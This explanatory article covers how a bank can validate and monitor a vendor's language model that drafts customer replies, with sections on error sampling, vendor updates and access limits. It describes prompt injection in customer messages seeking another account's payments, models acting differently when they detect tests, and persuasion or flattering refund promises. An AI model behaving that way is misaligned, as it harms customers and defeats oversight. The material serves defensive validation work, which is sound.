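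*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that their umbrella group has published for examiners. Separate guidance on outside suppliers was still a proposal in November, when the federal agencies extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

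### A model that drafts replies to customers

Suppose a bank answers 20,000 written customer questions a month about fees, lost cards and disputed payments. It wants a vendor's language model to draft the replies, and staff will read each draft before sending it. The model runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor trained it first by next-token prediction, then on examples of good replies, and finally by reinforcement learning on scores from human raters.

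A validator can use the training objectives alone to list errors to look for. The bank's card replacement fee may not appear in the training text, so a model that has to state it from memory will probably make it up, as models do with birthdays. The bank's software should therefore include the fee schedule and the customer's record in every prompt.

The model may make mistakes for customers with unusual terms, even when the correct terms are in the prompt. If the bank charges $37 where most web pages give $35, the model may write $35, much as GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own". If the raters used in training preferred replies that pleased the customer, the model may also promise refunds that the bank doesn't owe.

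Each item is a reason to run a test, but none gives an error rate. The rate matters because a bank might accept a drafting tool that gets one fee in 10,000 wrong but not one that gets one in ten wrong. The training objectives also give no indication of abilities that nobody at the bank has thought of.

### Training data, including the bank's own letters

The vendor may describe the training data only in a page of broad categories, such as web pages, books and code. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold proprietary code, data or methods, but still expects banks to understand a vendor's model, including its design and development data. That expectation doesn't formally extend to generative AI, though a bank could adopt it as its own policy.

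Even a list of the broad categories of training text is useful. If the text contains public code, the validator should assume that the model can write programs. If the list gives the date the collection ends, the validator can work out which changes in banking rules the model cannot have read about. The list doesn't show how well the model learned any of this. It also doesn't show whether the training text included the questions and answers on the bank's public help page, so those questions may not be a fair test.

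The bank knows much more about any data it supplies itself. Suppose the vendor offers to train the model further on 50,000 of the bank's past replies. The loss would then reward the model for matching those replies, including their mistakes. If a validator reads 400 of them and finds eight that give the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, about 1,000 of the 50,000 probably do, and the bank should correct or remove them before training. For customised models within the scope of SR 26-2, the agencies advise banks to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

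### The vendor's tests

The vendor's benchmark scores help a validator rule out weak models and compare strong ones. To interpret them, the validator needs to know which version of the model the vendor tested, what prompts it used, and how many attempts it allowed per problem.

A benchmark's relevance is harder to establish. HumanEval scores did not usefully predict which base models would become good coding agents, although both tasks involve programming. A benchmark of school mathematics or law examinations has even less in common with a letter about a card fee. The vendor may also not have measured some things that matter to a bank, such as persuasion.

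The validator can get more evidence by giving the same questions to a second vendor's model. If the two drafts disagree about an amount or a deadline, at least one is wrong, so these are good drafts for a person to read first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models trained on many of the same web pages may repeat the same mistake. The Federal Reserve has a similar concern that errors in a bank's models can coincide if the models rely on common data or methods.

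### Tests on the bank's own questions

The best evidence about the drafts comes from real questions that customers have sent the bank. Readers who know the products compare each draft with the customer's record and mark serious errors, such as a wrong amount or deadline, or a promise the bank can't keep.

Suppose the bank's validators check n randomly chosen drafts and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the test.

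| Drafts checked, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty drafts a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Even if readers find no faults in 300 drafts, the bank could still be sending 200 faulty drafts a month. To show that it sends no more than two, readers would have to check more drafts than the bank sends in a month.

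A random sample also contains few of the cases most likely to go wrong. The validator should add a separate set of hard cases, such as questions about unusual fees, messages from bereaved relatives, angry complaints and messages that mix two problems. This set shows which kinds of question the bank should keep away from the model, but it can't give an error rate for ordinary mail because the validator chose it to be difficult.

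A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so repeated tests are useful too. If a message leads to a harmful draft once in 20 attempts on average, the chance of seeing one is 5 percent with a single attempt and 92 percent with 50.

Repetition is a poor substitute for new questions, however. With m questions and r drafts of each, the results tell a validator about as much about the overall error rate as

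m × r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

separate questions would. Here ρ measures how far errors cluster on the same questions, from 0 if they don't cluster at all to 1 if a question always produces the same result. With 300 questions, ten drafts of each and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 drafts are worth about 545 questions. No number of further drafts could raise that above 600.

The test should also cover staff review, because customers receive what the staff send. A validator can plant one known error in each of 50 drafts and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 40, the best estimate is that one error in five gets through, so 200 faulty drafts a month would produce about 40 faulty letters. With 50 planted errors, the true share that gets through could be from about 10 to 34 percent. Staff who know about the test will probably also read more carefully than they would on a busy day months later.

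### Monitoring after approval

A bank can check a credit scorecard's forecasts once borrowers have repaid or defaulted. A language model's letter about fees has no such outcome to check against. Complaints undercount the errors, because a customer given a wrong deadline may miss the real one without ever learning why. For outcomes analysis, the bank therefore needs experts to check a sample of the letters it sent.

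The bank can also record staff edits to the drafts at no extra cost. A rise in edits to one type of letter may point to a change in a product or in the model. A fall could mean that the drafts have improved or that staff are reading them less carefully. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Edits and samples are much better for tracking average performance than for detecting rare events.

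The validator should insist on advance notice of vendor updates and run the full test set on each new version before the bank switches to it, because random checks can take months to reveal a rise in serious errors. Suppose an update doubles the rate of these errors from 1 to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by comparing random samples, the bank would need to check about 2,300 letters from each version. At 100 checks a week, that would take more than five months, during which the new version would produce about a thousand more faulty drafts than the old one would have. An update can also change how persuasive a model is, as happened with GPT-4o.

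### Persuasion and code

A bank wants a model that writes correct letters, but a model that writes clear, factual replies may also talk customers out of valid complaints or into expensive overdrafts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political conversations, prompting models for facts and evidence made them more persuasive.

A validator can use volunteers to test whether the model's letter refusing a refund changes how justified a complaint seems. One group reads the bank's existing letter, another reads the model's, and both rate from 0 to 100 how justified they think a complaint would be. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. The result would apply only to that letter, and would not show how persuasive the model could be with a different instruction.

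The bank might also train for persuasion without meaning to. Suppose a manager has the model write a dozen drafts of every reply and adds software that picks the one least likely to lead to another complaint. Nearly the same method made a small Llama model more persuasive. Customers complain less when the bank solves their problem, but also when a letter convinces them they have no case. The validator should review the selection rule as a training objective, even though it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

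With code, the validator should focus mainly on what the model can access. Most large models can write programs, and the strongest can write exploits, so the validator gains little from checking whether this one can. A program in a draft letter does nothing unless other software runs it. The validator should check that the bank's systems treat drafts as plain text, that the model has no tool for running commands, and that it can read only the record of the customer concerned.

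Customers' messages need the same care, because they can contain instructions to the model, such as a request to list recent payments from another account. Testers can try hundreds of these instructions and find some that work, but they can't show that none will. If the software never gives the model another customer's payments, the model can't disclose them, however the customer words the request.

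### Why a good test result may not last

A poor prompt affects tests for wanted and unwanted abilities differently. If the bank's prompt is poor, the drafts will be worse than they could be, but the test will still correctly show how the tool performs with that prompt. In a test for a dangerous ability, a poor prompt can make the model seem safer than it is, since someone else may find a better prompt, as researchers did for PaLM on school mathematics.

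Safety margins allow for some of the differences between testing and actual use. In the persuasion experiments, choosing among a dozen replies increased the small Llama model's effect by half, so a bank that considers an effect of nine points unacceptable could set the limit at six points in an ordinary test. Similarly, a bank that can tolerate serious errors in 1 percent of drafts could require evidence that the rate is below 0.5 percent. That takes about 600 drafts without a serious error, instead of 300. The margin covers modest changes in customers' questions and in the staff's attention.

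A margin has to come from experience with a similar ability, though. A 50% gain on persuasion doesn't help a bank predict the gain on exploits, where Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6. A percentage margin also doesn't work for a score of zero, because the result is still zero.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results may have no stable relation to its behaviour in real use, and a bank cannot then correct for the difference by adding a margin.

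A bank can reduce this problem for ordinary letters by running the model on the live queue for a month while staff continue to write the replies themselves. The model then receives the same letters it would receive in use, and the validator can compare its error rate on them with its rate on the earlier test set. A large difference is a warning, though a change in the mix of questions could also cause one. Tests for exploits or manipulation are harder to disguise because real customers rarely send requests like the ones in those tests.

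The same report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risks in practice. Several causes of such a gap are easy to foresee in a bank, and more tests before launch would help little with any of them. The bank may introduce a new fee after launch that none of the test questions covered. Staff who have seen many good drafts may stop checking the figures. Customers may learn that a model writes the replies and start writing to it differently.

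### Design, outcomes or limits on use

People disagree about which of these kinds of evidence should matter most. One view is that banks should keep the design review but extend it to training data and the model's internals. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation even for banks adopting AI, but asked regulators to clarify it. SR 26-2 supports a broader review in principle because it includes data selection and allows interpretability measures.

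The best argument for this view is that a design review helps validators find failures they would otherwise miss. Someone who understands next-token training will think to test the $37 fee, and someone who reads the past letters will find the wrong deadline before the model learns it. Examining a model's internals can also show why it makes a mistake, as it did with the taxi model. A bank would want to know whether a model that gave a wrong fee misread the schedule or ignored it, because the remedies differ.

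The bank in the example can't inspect the model's internals, though, because they are on the vendor's computers. The bank's staff could inspect an open model, but research teams that have done so still disagree about whether such models plan their rhymes. A bank can reasonably demand information about the data, but it can't yet expect to use interpretability measures to certify that a model will get fees right.

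People who would rely on outcomes can point out that training objectives predicted many results badly, including persuasiveness. A bank can count the deadlines a model gets wrong without a theory of the model, even if the vendor reveals nothing. The bank is also in a better position than a developer testing a model for every possible use, because it has a narrow task and thousands of past examples.

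This works well for frequent errors that someone can recognise, but badly for rare errors, as the table of sample sizes shows, and for harm that the customer never notices. It also requires the bank to wait for errors to happen, including some it may not be willing to accept even once, such as disclosing a customer's payments to a stranger.

The remaining view is that neither kind of evidence is good enough, so banks should limit what the model may do. In 2011 the Federal Reserve had already told banks that lacked the data for normal validation to pay more attention to a model's limitations, and listed restrictions on use among the remedies. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework develops this idea. Before deployment, a bank may specify a system's intended and excluded uses, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must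 review or stop it.

A limit can work even if validators know nothing about the model's abilities. A model with no connection to the payment system can't issue a refund, however capable it is, and the same will be true of next year's version. Validators are also more likely to get the changes they ask for when those changes are limits. SR 11-7 made the influence to bring about changes part of an effective review, and a bank has full control over a model's permissions but little influence over how a vendor trains it.

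Limits on access don't prevent harm caused by the text itself. A letter that is persuasive or gives a wrong deadline can do harm once it is sent, whatever else the model has access to. To prevent this, the bank depends on its staff and on tests of accuracy. In this example, the bank should rely first on limits for code, payments and other customers' data, and use tests on real questions to decide which letters the model may draft. Knowing the model's objective and training data is most useful for choosing those tests.

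Limits on a model's use also tend to loosen. If the drafts are good for a year, someone will propose sending routine replies without review. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider further analysis before extending a model beyond its original purpose, and this change would need that analysis even though the model and its error rate would stay the same. With the figures above, removing staff review would raise the number of faulty letters reaching customers from about 40 a month to 200.
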